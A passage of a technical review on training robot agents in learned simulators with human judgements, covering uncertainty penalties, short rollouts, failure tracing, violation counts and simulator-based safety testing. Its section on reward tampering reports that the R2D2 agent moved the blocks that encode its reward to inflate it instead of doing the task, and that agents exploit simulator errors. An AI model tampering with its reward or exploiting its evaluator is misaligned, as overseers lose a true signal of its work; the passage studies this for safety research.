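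In Car Racing, the simulator trained with dropout had a higher error on held-out recordings than the ordinary one (3.57 compared with 3.10), so more accurate predictions can't explain the improvement. A policy trained in this simulator with dropout turned off scored −36. Wellmer and Kwok conclude that errors were harder to exploit because the policy had to succeed in many variants of the simulator. Switching between two separately trained simulators at each episode brought no improvement (a score of 398), but two is a very small number of variants.

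Like the right temperature, the right dropout rate has to be found through real trials. Returns rose up to a rate of about 10%, but somewhere between 10% and 20% the variants became too different from the game. The variants also all come from one network trained on one set of recordings, so if no recording shows a wet road, switching off units is unlikely to produce one.

Averaging over variants can also favour unsafe plans. Suppose a risky plan scores 10 points in 19 out of 20 variants and loses 50 in the last, where the robot falls. Its average is 7 points, so training selects it over a safe plan that always scores 5.

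### Penalties for what the simulator does not know

A penalty for uncertainty addresses this by making the agent avoid places where the simulator may be wrong. The policy trains on the reward

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where r̂ is the predicted reward, u estimates how unreliable the simulator is for that state and action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Dann and colleagues cite two papers from 2020 for this idea, by Yu and colleagues, whose method is called MOPO, and by Kidambi and colleagues. A common estimate of u, as in Sim-OPRL, is the disagreement between several simulators trained on the same recordings.

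Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reward model is correct, and u is at least as large as the total-variation error for every state and action. Then, by reasoning similar to the simulation lemma, the simulator's error at one step can change the predicted return by at most γu/(1 − γ). If λ = γ/(1 − γ), the penalised return in the simulator is never higher than the real return, so a policy with a high penalised return also has a high real return.

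For γ = 0.99, λ is 99. An uncertainty of 0.001 then subtracts about 0.1 points per step, and an uncertainty just above 0.01 cancels the highest possible reward. An agent with this penalty would rarely leave the regions that the simulator predicts almost perfectly. A smaller λ allows it to act but gives up the guarantee, and nobody can tell from the simulator alone which smaller value is safe.

The guarantee also depends on u being large wherever the simulator is wrong. If every driver turned away at the edge, the simulators might all predict that robots turn there, and the penalty would be close to zero. Ha and Schmidhuber similarly judged that earlier methods with built-in uncertainty estimates help to some extent but do not fully solve the problem.

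The work on learning from human judgements offers little direct evidence. Pace and colleagues found that Sim-OPRL did worse without its penalty, but their test problem was very small. Even so, the penalty fits the safety aim better than randomisation does. The recordings mostly show places where people drove without an accident, so an agent that stays close to them tends to stay where it is safe. However, it may miss better ways of doing the task.

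### Shorter simulations from recorded starting points

Errors have less time to build up in a short simulation. With δ = 0.001, Lobel and Parr's limit on overlap allows up to half of all simulated trajectories to have gone wrong after 700 steps, the length of the phone-packing task in WoVR+. If the task is split into four simulations of 175 steps, each starting from a real recorded situation, at most 16% of trajectories go wrong in each.

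*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts some simulations from recorded frames just before a decisive moment, such as when the current policy tends to miss its grasp. In one example, a simulation from the beginning of the task showed a successful grasp where the real robot failed, while a simulation started close to the grasp correctly showed the failure. The training objective also divides by the length of each simulation, so a step in a short simulation counts for more than a step in a long one.

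WoVR+ adds a separate reward for completing each stage of a task. Its phone-packing results suggest that short simulations only partly explain its success. When all simulations started near the last stage, the robot packed the phone in 50% of trials, no more than when they started at the beginning of the task. It reached 75% after practising all four stages equally. Each version had 20 trials, so small differences mean little. Short simulations also cut the time for a policy update from 121 minutes to 28.

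This remedy has two limits when the aim is to avoid accidents. The method can start only from recorded situations, so practising near a hazard requires recordings made near it. A short simulation may also end before the harm appears. If a robot leaves a cup half over the edge of a table and the cup falls 300 steps later, a 175-step simulation counts as a success. A critic network or a separate reward for where the cup ends up could account for the later fall, but safety would then depend on the accuracy of that critic or reward.

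### Smoother exploration inside the simulator

To discover better behaviour, a policy must try actions slightly different from those it would normally choose. The policies in WoVR+ issue commands in blocks, and the usual way to explore is to add independent random noise to every command in a block. This makes the arm jitter in a way that no demonstration shows, so the simulator predicts the results badly.

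Zhou and colleagues instead draw the noise once and add it to all the commands in the block. Each command is still as random as before, but all the commands in the block shift by the same amount. For a block of 16 commands and noise with a standard deviation of σ, the average shift over the block has a standard deviation of σ with shared noise, compared with σ/4 with independent noise, because independent deviations mostly cancel out. The arm therefore moves further from its usual path, with less shaking. Reducing the independent noise would also reduce the shaking, but it weakens exploration, and the researchers found that it made training less stable.

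The two kinds of noise were compared in two RoboTwin tasks. The policies trained in the same learned simulator, with the same rewards and number of attempts. The table gives success rates from random starting positions.

| Policy updates | Bottle, shared noise | Bottle, independent noise | Bell, shared noise | Bell, independent noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.7% | 70.7% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| 10 | 77.0% | 65.6% | 81.3% | 75.8% |
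| 30 | 86.3% | 78.5% | 86.3% | 74.2% |
| 50 | 91.8% | 74.2% | 93.8% | 86.3% |

With independent noise, progress was erratic, and early training made the policy for the bottle worse. Better predictions may not be the only reason for the difference, because smoother movements might also be easier to learn from in a perfect simulator. But the change takes almost no extra effort and needs no new recordings. Its main drawback is probably that the policy tries few quick corrections within a block, which could matter if an object starts to slip.

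### New recordings, and the return of the safety problem

All the remedies so far work with a fixed set of recordings. When a policy's behaviour has moved away from what they show, the most direct remedy is to record what it does now and train the simulator further on the new recordings. Ha and Schmidhuber proposed repeating this process for harder tasks, in which an agent can reach some situations only after it has learned to act well.

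WoVR goes through the loop once. It was tested on LIBERO, a set of tasks in a hand-built simulator, starting from a policy trained on one demonstration per task. This initial policy made 1,500 recordings for each group of ten tasks, and the improved policy later made another 1,000. Average success rose from 40.5% to 69.5%. *WMPO*'s method reached 50.9% with the same total of 2,500 recordings, and ordinary trial and error reached 44.6% with 2,500 attempts. WoVR also uses short simulations and a different simulator from WMPO's, so the comparison does not show how much the new recordings contributed.

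Making these recordings brings back the safety problem, because a partly trained agent has to act in the real environment. If the policy that made the second set succeeded between 40.5% and 69.5% of the time, roughly 300 to 600 of the 1,000 attempts failed. Such failures are harmless in LIBERO, but on a platform without a railing each could be a fall. The improved policy may also be more dangerous than its overall success rate suggests, because its training selected for behaviour that the old simulator overrates. The real-robot training for the six WoVR+ tasks avoided making such recordings.

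The conflict is sharpest when researchers choose new recordings to be as informative as possible. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest rewarding the agent in the actual environment for reaching situations that the simulator predicts badly. This reward is the penalty λu with its sign reversed, so it sends the agent to the places that a cautious agent would avoid.

Dann and colleagues develop a related idea into a game between two players. One chooses a policy π to make the simulator as misleading as possible, and the other adjusts the simulator M̂ to limit the damage:

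min over M̂ of max over π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|,

where V_π(M) is the policy's return in the real environment M and V_π(M̂) its return in the simulator. This goes straight to the worst-case error that the lemma needs. It also ignores errors that don't affect the return. If a television shows static in the background, the simulator need not learn to predict it. To find the worst policy, they train an agent whose reward is an estimate of the simulator's error at each step, then collect data where that agent goes. In a test with simple 2D dynamics, the method reduced prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in simulation came close to the best possible real performance.

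Nobody should run the worst policy in a real environment that contains hazards, but the search for that policy can take place in software. A careful driver could then record the situations it reveals, or a test could recreate them with harmless objects. For hazards too dangerous to approach at all, human comparisons like those in RENEW could correct the simulator.

### Finding the error behind a failure

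Each remedy addresses a particular cause, so after a failure it helps to know which error was responsible. Researchers can inspect the plans that the agent rejected, as Rahtz and colleagues did in the 3D game, and can also replay in the simulator the commands that it carried out. If the simulated robot stays on the platform when the real one fell, the simulator's dynamics are wrong. If the simulated robot also falls but the predicted reward is high, the reward model is wrong. If it falls and the predicted reward is low, the planner probably had no better plan among its 128 candidates.

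This works well when the failure follows soon after the error. In a long episode, hundreds of predictions may differ from reality before the failure, most of them harmlessly. Li and colleagues introduced *counterfactual debugging* to find the few that caused the failure. The method needs one recorded real trajectory, the policy, and a simulator that can start from any state in the recording.

The method replays the trajectory but replaces the real outcomes at selected steps with the simulator's predictions. If the trajectory then departs from the recorded one, the simulator generates the rest. The change in return measures the combined loss from those steps. To divide this loss between individual steps, the method uses the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result. Suppose that replacing step A alone recovers 2 points, replacing step B alone recovers 3, and replacing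 both recovers 6. A adds 2 points if it is replaced first and 3 if it is replaced second, so its share is the average, 2.5. B's share is 3.5, and the two shares add up to 6.

Trying every subset of steps is impossible for long trajectories, since 1,860 steps have 2¹⁸⁶⁰ subsets. The method instead splits the trajectory into two equal blocks, drops any block with no effect, and keeps halving the rest. This takes 11 rounds for 1,860 steps.

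The main example is the video game Pong. The unmodified game stood in for the learned simulator, and a trained agent scored 21 in it, the highest possible score. The "real" environment was the same game with 15 blackouts, each hiding the screen from the agent for one step. There the agent scored 15. Li and colleagues found that only 2 of the blackouts, at steps 536 and 1,311, explained the loss of six points. The agent recovered from the other 13 without losing a point. It lost a point from the first harmful blackout only at about step 600, so somebody looking at the moment of the loss would have missed the blackout.

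The method needed 156 simulated replays for this. A version without the halving failed to find the cause in trajectories of 1,000 steps or more, even with 5,000 replays. But Pong is a favourable case, because the researchers had inserted the faults themselves and the "simulator" was perfect apart from the missing blackouts. The method also assumes that few steps are responsible and that their effects point in the same direction. With K responsible steps, the number of replays can grow in proportion to 2ᴷ, so many small errors would make the method impractical.

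The researchers also tested two learned simulators. One of them, DIAMOND, overestimated the agent's return in Pong by an average of 0.6 points after 100 steps and 23.9 after 2,000. In one case it showed the ball passing the opponent, which gave the agent a point it had not won. Inserting the real outcome of one step, taken five steps earlier, corrected the score. In the 14 Pong trajectories where the return was wrong after 100 steps, it took an average of 2.7 such insertions to reach the real result. When the researchers instead chose steps by the error in the predicted picture, it took 6.0.

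The second simulator, LeWM, predicts how a robot arm will move a cube. It predicted success in 21 of 23 episodes that had failed. Its errors were harder to trace. With each trajectory divided into ten blocks, replacing fewer than five of them corrected the prediction in only 18 of 45 failures.

Li and colleagues suggest collecting new recordings at the steps the method identifies, but have not tested whether this improves the simulator. The search is safe because it never returns to the real environment, but it can begin only after the agent has failed there at least once.

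## How many unsafe events remain, and what the safety claim assumes

Tracing a failure to its cause is useful, but the procedure is meant to prevent real failures. Its measured success depends on which stages are included when counting them.

### Violations at each stage

Violations can happen while people or agents record experience, while the reward model learns, during trial runs to choose settings, and after deployment. If the finished agent runs for N episodes with an average of p violations per episode, the expected total is

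V = V_recording + V_reward + V_trials + N·p.

If people judge only imagined clips, V_reward is zero by design. This improves on earlier methods of learning from feedback, but the other three terms can still be large.

| Work | While recording | While learning the reward | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* | Random driving in Car Racing, possibly unsafe; no recordings needed in navigation | None | None in navigation |
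| Rahtz and colleagues | Mistakes by contractors | None | Very few falls; more contacts with the red blocks |
| Kazantzidis and colleagues | Deliberate bad driving in some of 600 episodes | None | Almost none on the simple track with the best settings; some with potholes and other cars |

Kazantzidis and colleagues report zero unsafe states in training for DROPJ, ReQueST and the other variants they tested, because all of this training takes place in the learned simulator. DrQ-v2, a standard reinforcement learning agent that practised in the game itself, went through thousands of unsafe steps before it reached its best performance. But that count of zero excludes the 600 recorded episodes, which contain up to 600,000 steps at 1,000 steps per episode. If 1% of those steps were on the grass, the recordings would contain 6,000 unsafe steps. A group that makes its own recordings, instead of using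 existing ones, should include these unsafe steps in its total.

The studies also count unsafe events differently. In the 3D game, a fall ends the episode and counts once. In Car Racing, every step on the grass counts, so one 60-step excursion counts as much as 60 one-step excursions.

Recording happens only once, but violations after deployment add up as the agent is used. Suppose method A causes 300 violations before deployment and method B causes 900, but A's agent causes 0.01 more violations per episode after deployment than B's. After 60,000 episodes, the totals are equal. A low count in training therefore matters most when the agent will act for a short time or when p is very small.

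Small tests can't show that p, the true share of episodes with a violation, is very small. If n independent test episodes pass without a violation, p could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. This is 26% for 10 episodes, 3% for 100 and 0.2% for 1,500. Kazantzidis and colleagues tested each model in ten drives, so a model that never touched the grass in those tests could still touch it in up to 26% of drives. Showing that fewer than one episode in 10,000 contains a violation would take about 30,000 episodes without one.

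### Falls in the 3D game

Rahtz and colleagues give the fullest count of unsafe events. Their arena has two apples in the open and a third behind a gate. An episode ends when the agent eats the third apple or after 900 steps. In the *cliff-edge* version, the arena has no walls, and a fall ends the episode. In the *dangerous-blocks* version, the agent must not touch two red blocks. Each version comes in three sizes, with the apples the same distance from the agent's starting point in all three. Larger arenas are easier because they leave more room between the apples and the hazard.

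The main comparison is with R2D2, a standard agent that learns by trial and error from the game's true rewards. Another agent moves at random, in a pattern the researchers designed to cover the arena well. For each of the six arenas, the researchers trained three reward models and tested each in five runs of 100 episodes, or 1,500 episodes per arena. R2D2 and the random agent had ten runs each. The results are medians over the runs. All 15 ReQueST runs for an arena share one simulator and one set of sketches, so they don't measure how much the results would vary with other drivers or judges.

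| Agent in the cliff-edge arenas | Apples eaten, out of 3 | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | 2 | In training, 3 to 20 times fewer than R2D2, all by contractors |
| R2D2 | 3 | More than 900 in training, even in the best case |
| Random movement | 1 | In about half of 100 test episodes |

If R2D2 falls 900 times, a 3- to 20-fold reduction leaves 45 to 300 falls. More careful contractors might bring the number close to zero, but Rahtz and colleagues didn't test this. The apples also matter for judging safety, because an agent that stood still would never fall. ReQueST's agent did most of the task, although not as well as R2D2.

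R2D2 is a weak baseline for safety because its only means of avoiding danger while it learns is a penalty of 1 for each fall. The factor of 3 to 20 therefore measures the improvement over ordinary trial and error, not over other safe-learning methods. However, R2D2 was given the true rewards, while ReQueST had to learn them from people.

The published training counts also omit V_trials, any falls that occurred while the researchers tried out agents in the game to choose settings for ReQueST's reward model and for R2D2. They exclude effects on the people involved too, such as the mild motion sickness that contractors reported in one round of feedback because of interface delays.

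When Rahtz and colleagues left out every recording with a violation, the agent was about as safe as before in both versions of the game. For this test they replaced the simulator, the clips, the sketches and the reward models, so no part of the training relied on a recorded accident. Leaving out the recordings didn't reduce the number of falls during data collection, because the researchers deleted them after the contractors had already fallen. The remaining recordings also came from people who had explored the edges on purpose.

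### Tampering with the reward

The red blocks test whether an agent interferes with its own reward signal. In this setup, which Rahtz and colleagues took from a framework called REALab, the game sends the learner its reward through the distance between two blocks. The game places them about a metre apart, and the learner's reward is the distance between them minus that metre. To send a reward of 1, the game moves the *offset block* one metre further away.

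Bumping into the offset block corrupts the reward only briefly, because the game puts the block back at the next step. Moving the other block, the *base block*, corrupts every later reward in the episode. If the agent pushes the base block one metre further from the offset block with 800 steps left, it collects about 800 extra points, compared with 3 points for eating all three apples.

R2D2 learned to move the blocks as far apart as possible, which kept its reward high until the end of the episode. The small rewards for apples no longer affected its behaviour, and it barely did the task. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task in these arenas. It touched the blocks more often than it fell off the edge in the other version, which the researchers attribute to the blocks being hard to avoid in the smaller arenas.

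Two features of ReQueST probably contributed. Its agent gets its rewards from the reward model, so moving a block earns it nothing, and contractors gave the lowest score to any clip in which the agent came close to a block. The experiment doesn't separate these effects. It also tests an easy case of tampering, because the blocks were bright red and the instructions told people to look for them. Reward models also have weaknesses. The agent that turned away from apples to collect a bonus left the blocks alone but still earned reward it should not have received.

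### Three assumptions that all have to hold

The agent learns to avoid a hazard only if the simulator represents it accurately, people recognise it, and the reward model generalises their judgement to new situations. If each of these three assumptions holds for 90% of hazards, independently of the others, the agent can learn to avoid about 73% of them (0.9³).

People are good at recognising simple hazards. Two people who judged the same Car Racing clips rarely disagreed about whether the car had left the road. Other dangers depend on things a clip may not show. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) mentions plastic on a stove, and a silent video may not show whether the stove is hot. Rahtz and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that people can recognise unsafe behaviour in tasks of current interest. They think this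 assumption may be too strong for the future, because an AI system might find ways to tamper that are harmful precisely because people can't recognise them. They point to research on *scalable oversight*, which looks for ways to help people judge behaviour they could not evaluate unaided.

The assumption about the simulator has held up worst. Yang and colleagues measured how often simulators showed a failure when the actions should have caused one. The 2-billion-parameter version of DreamDojo did so in 48.7% of cases. After further training on recordings of a particular robot, most of them successes, its completion rate on ordinary tasks rose from 14% to 92%, but the share of failures it showed fell to 23.1%. The 14-billion-parameter version showed only 12.8% of failures both before and after this training. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests a small test set, so modest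 differences mean little. But the smaller model's drop is large, and it came from a step that any team would take to adapt a general simulator to its own robot.

Evidence on the reward model is mixed. The experiment without recorded falls is encouraging, since people's judgements of near-edge clips were enough to keep the agent on the platform. Kazantzidis and colleagues also took a model trained with potholes and tested it on a track without them. The agent still drove efficiently but occasionally touched the grass, which they think was due to simulator errors around the kerb. Adding a hazard that nobody had judged, rather than removing one, would have been a harder test and more relevant to safety.

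### How a missing hazard goes unnoticed

Suppose people recorded all the driving on the platform in dry weather, but the robot has to work in the rain. The simulator has no examples of wheels slipping, so it shows the robot braking normally at the edge. The person watching sees the robot stop in time and gives the clip a good score, which is correct for that clip. The reward model learns this score accurately. The planner then chooses a fast approach to the edge because it has the highest predicted return.

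Held-out recordings would not reveal the problem because they are also from dry days. Penalizing disagreement between the simulators would not reveal it either if they all predict normal braking.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this kind of problem a common-mode failure in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works. Components that share data or internal representations can all fail for the same reason. They assign a failure to the earliest stage at which safety-relevant information went wrong. By that rule, a fall in the rain is a data failure, and neither better judges nor a better planner would fix it. They also warn that a latent state can be good enough for the task but not for safety. If wet floors never affected the reward in the recordings, a network may drop the shine of the water from its latent state, and no later stage can recover it.

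*StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a driving simulator called Vista, one that had not trained on collisions and one that had trained further on recordings with collisions. It then searched for videos in which the car crashes. The first version could not produce a crash even with the search, and its videos matched the description of a collision less well than videos the second version generated at random.

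ReQueST's search for low predicted reward can find bad outcomes that people rarely see, but only if the simulator can show them. To find the others, someone has to list possible hazards from a source other than the recordings, such as accident reports, and then check whether the recordings contain each one.

### What other methods need

The procedure's weaknesses have to be set against those of the alternatives.

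| Method | What it needs | Where accidents can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Learned simulator with human judgements | Broad recordings, people to judge clips | Recording, trial runs, deployment |
| Human intervention | A person who can block every unsafe action in time | Whenever the person misses one |
| Constrained learning | A measure of cost, usually also a reward function | Training, if it takes place in the real environment; deployment, within the allowed limit |
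| Offline learning | Recordings with rewards | Recording, and a first trial without any rehearsal |
| Run-time filter | A rule or model of danger, and time to react | Hazards it does not cover, and late reactions |

*Human intervention* needs no simulator. Rahtz and colleagues cite a 2017 method by Saunders and colleagues in which a person watches the agent train and blocks unsafe actions. If the agent would have fallen 900 times and the person prevents 99% of those falls, nine real falls remain. Kazantzidis and colleagues object mainly to the burden. Either the person has to watch all the time, or the agent has to recognise when to ask and pause its task while it waits, which a moving car can't simply do.

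*Constrained learning* keeps danger separate from reward. With c as the cost, for example 1 for each fall, the agent looks for the policy that maximises

E[Σ r(s, a)] subject to E[Σ c(s, a)] ≤ d.

A common method trains the policy on r − λc and raises λ while the average cost exceeds the limit d. SafeDreamer, which Wang and colleagues list among defences at the planning stage, combines a cost limit with a learned simulator. Separating cost from reward means that faster progress can't compensate for a cost above the limit, as it could with a single reward model. But the limit usually applies to an average, so a policy that falls ten times in 1,000 episodes is acceptable when d = 0.01.

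The larger obstacle is that somebody has to supply the cost function. If a program can already detect unsafe states, constrained learning is a natural choice. If only people can, the cost function has to be learned from them, and the two approaches become more alike. In DROPJ, people already judge whether each clip is safe, so their answers could train a separate cost model. Rahtz and colleagues say that a comparison with a learned constraint would be invaluable, but they did not make one.

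*Offline learning* trains a policy directly on recordings. It carries the same recording risk, and people can judge only what the drivers did, so careful drivers would leave the reward model with few unsafe examples. Rahtz and colleagues note that without a simulator, there may be no way to estimate the agent's safety before it acts in the real environment. Simple imitation of people needs less data, but the demonstrators' performance limits how well it can do. That limit may be acceptable if the demonstrators are careful and accidents would do serious harm.

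A *run-time filter*, or shield, checks each action and replaces it if it would be unsafe. It can be very reliable for a hazard that a simple sensor can detect, provided it acts early enough. A robot moving at speed v, with a reaction delay t and braking deceleration b, needs a distance of

vt + v²/(2b)

to stop. At 1 metre per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, this is 45 centimetres. A filter that reacts 20 centimetres from the edge is too late.

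According to Wang and colleagues, a shield can keep behaviour within bounds only to the extent that it has authority to intervene, and it may hide a fault in the learned simulator that then goes unrepaired. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes recent filters that use a learned simulator to predict danger. Such a filter can cover hazards that are hard to express as rules, but if it uses the same simulator as the planner, it misses the same hazards as the planner. A sensor that measures the distance to the ground does not depend on the recordings. Filters work alongside any of the other methods, so there is little reason to treat them as an alternative to the procedure.

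### Testing the agent before it acts

A learned simulator can also be used to test the finished agent. The simulators of Rahtz and colleagues weren't accurate enough for this in 2022, but by 2025 the idea worked for short tasks. Choromanski and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict the views of four cameras from a first picture and a sequence of robot positions. They then had eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy, which acts on pictures and written instructions, control a simulated two-armed robot for eight seconds at a time. People judged whether each attempt succeeded.

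The tests covered 80 combinations of scene and instruction in five tasks. Across all their experiments, the researchers made more than 1,600 real attempts for comparison. The simulator ranked the policies accurately. On average, it predicted lower success rates than the real ones, unlike many of the simulators that Yang and colleagues tested.

The researchers also created unfamiliar scenes by editing the first picture to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or a new object to pick up. For the policy that did best in familiar scenes, the simulator correctly predicted that new objects would hurt performance most and soft toys least. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with real success rates, although over only a few conditions.

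To test safety, the researchers searched for scenes in which a reasonable instruction leads to harm. A language model generated scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous request, and a filter kept only those where both the picture and the request were needed to see the danger. In one, the simulated robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still lying on it. When the researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot did the same things.

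This is the clearest case so far of a learned simulator revealing unsafe robot behaviour before it happened in reality. However, the examples were selected, so nobody can calculate from them what share of dangerous behaviours the simulator would find, or how many of its alarms would be false. The simulator also had trouble with contact and small objects, and in one video a new object appeared from nowhere.

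*Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes from a wider set of studies that learned simulators can serve as high-fidelity verification tools before deployment. Much of this evidence consists of correlations between predicted and real success rates. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that these correlations can hide large errors about failure. It ran the same policies in seven learned simulators and in the environments they imitate. In the hand-built environment RoboTwin, the simulator DW05 had the highest correlation with true success rates, 0.597, but its correlation for the stage of the task at which different policies failed was only 0.052. Repeating the runs in RoboTwin itself gave correlations of 0.942 and 0.903 on these two measures, so chance explains little of the discrepancy.

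One policy had to arrange blocks by size. In RoboTwin, it failed while grasping the small block in 66% of attempts and while placing a block in 16%. In DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. Engineers who relied on DreamDojo would have tried to improve placing when they should have improved grasping.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at small changes in a scene that make a policy fail, which a safety test has to find. They selected 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions in RoboTwin where the true success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. In 400 of 420 comparisons (seven simulators on 60 pairs), the simulator understated the difference. For example, turning a bottle from −60° to −80° reduced one policy's success from 100% to 0%, but four simulators predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 points. The selection of pairs explains part of this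 pattern, because any imprecise predictor tends to understate differences that were chosen for being large.

A few simulated episodes can also miss a failure that the simulator can show. If 2% of the simulated videos of an action show a spill, ten random videos have only an 18% chance of including one. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 150 videos.

StressDream searches for these rare outcomes directly. For a given picture and sequence of actions, the video depends only on the random noise from which the generator starts. A vision-language model judges whether the video matches a description such as "the coffee beans spill". The search then adjusts the noise to increase

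log p(yes) − log p(no).

A second term keeps the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise, because unusual noise leads to impossible videos. In a test on 100 recorded failures of a robot arm, the simulator reproduced 54% of them with ordinary videos and 94% with the search. This test included only failures, so it could not measure false alarms. Seo and colleagues measured those on a simple simulated car whose true dynamics they knew. There the search found most of the possible failures and raised few false alarms, but it raised many without the second term. The main drawbacks are that the search is slow, since current simulators take minutes per video, and that somebody must first think of the failure and describe it.

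Wang and colleagues point out that a simulator's value as a test depends on how independent it is of the system being tested. The Gemini Robotics policies were trained on human demonstrations and never in the Veo simulator, so they could not have learned to exploit its errors. An agent that has trained or planned in a learned simulator should be tested in a different one, preferably built from other recordings.

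Wang and colleagues also separate four levels of evidence: accurate predictions, sound choices between plans, safe behaviour in tests, and safety maintained over long operation. Success at one level doesn't establish success at the next. The falls that Rahtz and colleagues counted in a game are evidence at the third level. None of the three main studies reached the fourth.

For now, simulated tests are more useful for identifying unsafe agents than for confirming that an agent is safe. If an accident occurs in simulation, engineers can often check it at low risk with props, as Choromanski and colleagues did with the scissors and the laptop. A test without accidents may mean that the agent is safe or that the simulator cannot reproduce what would go wrong.
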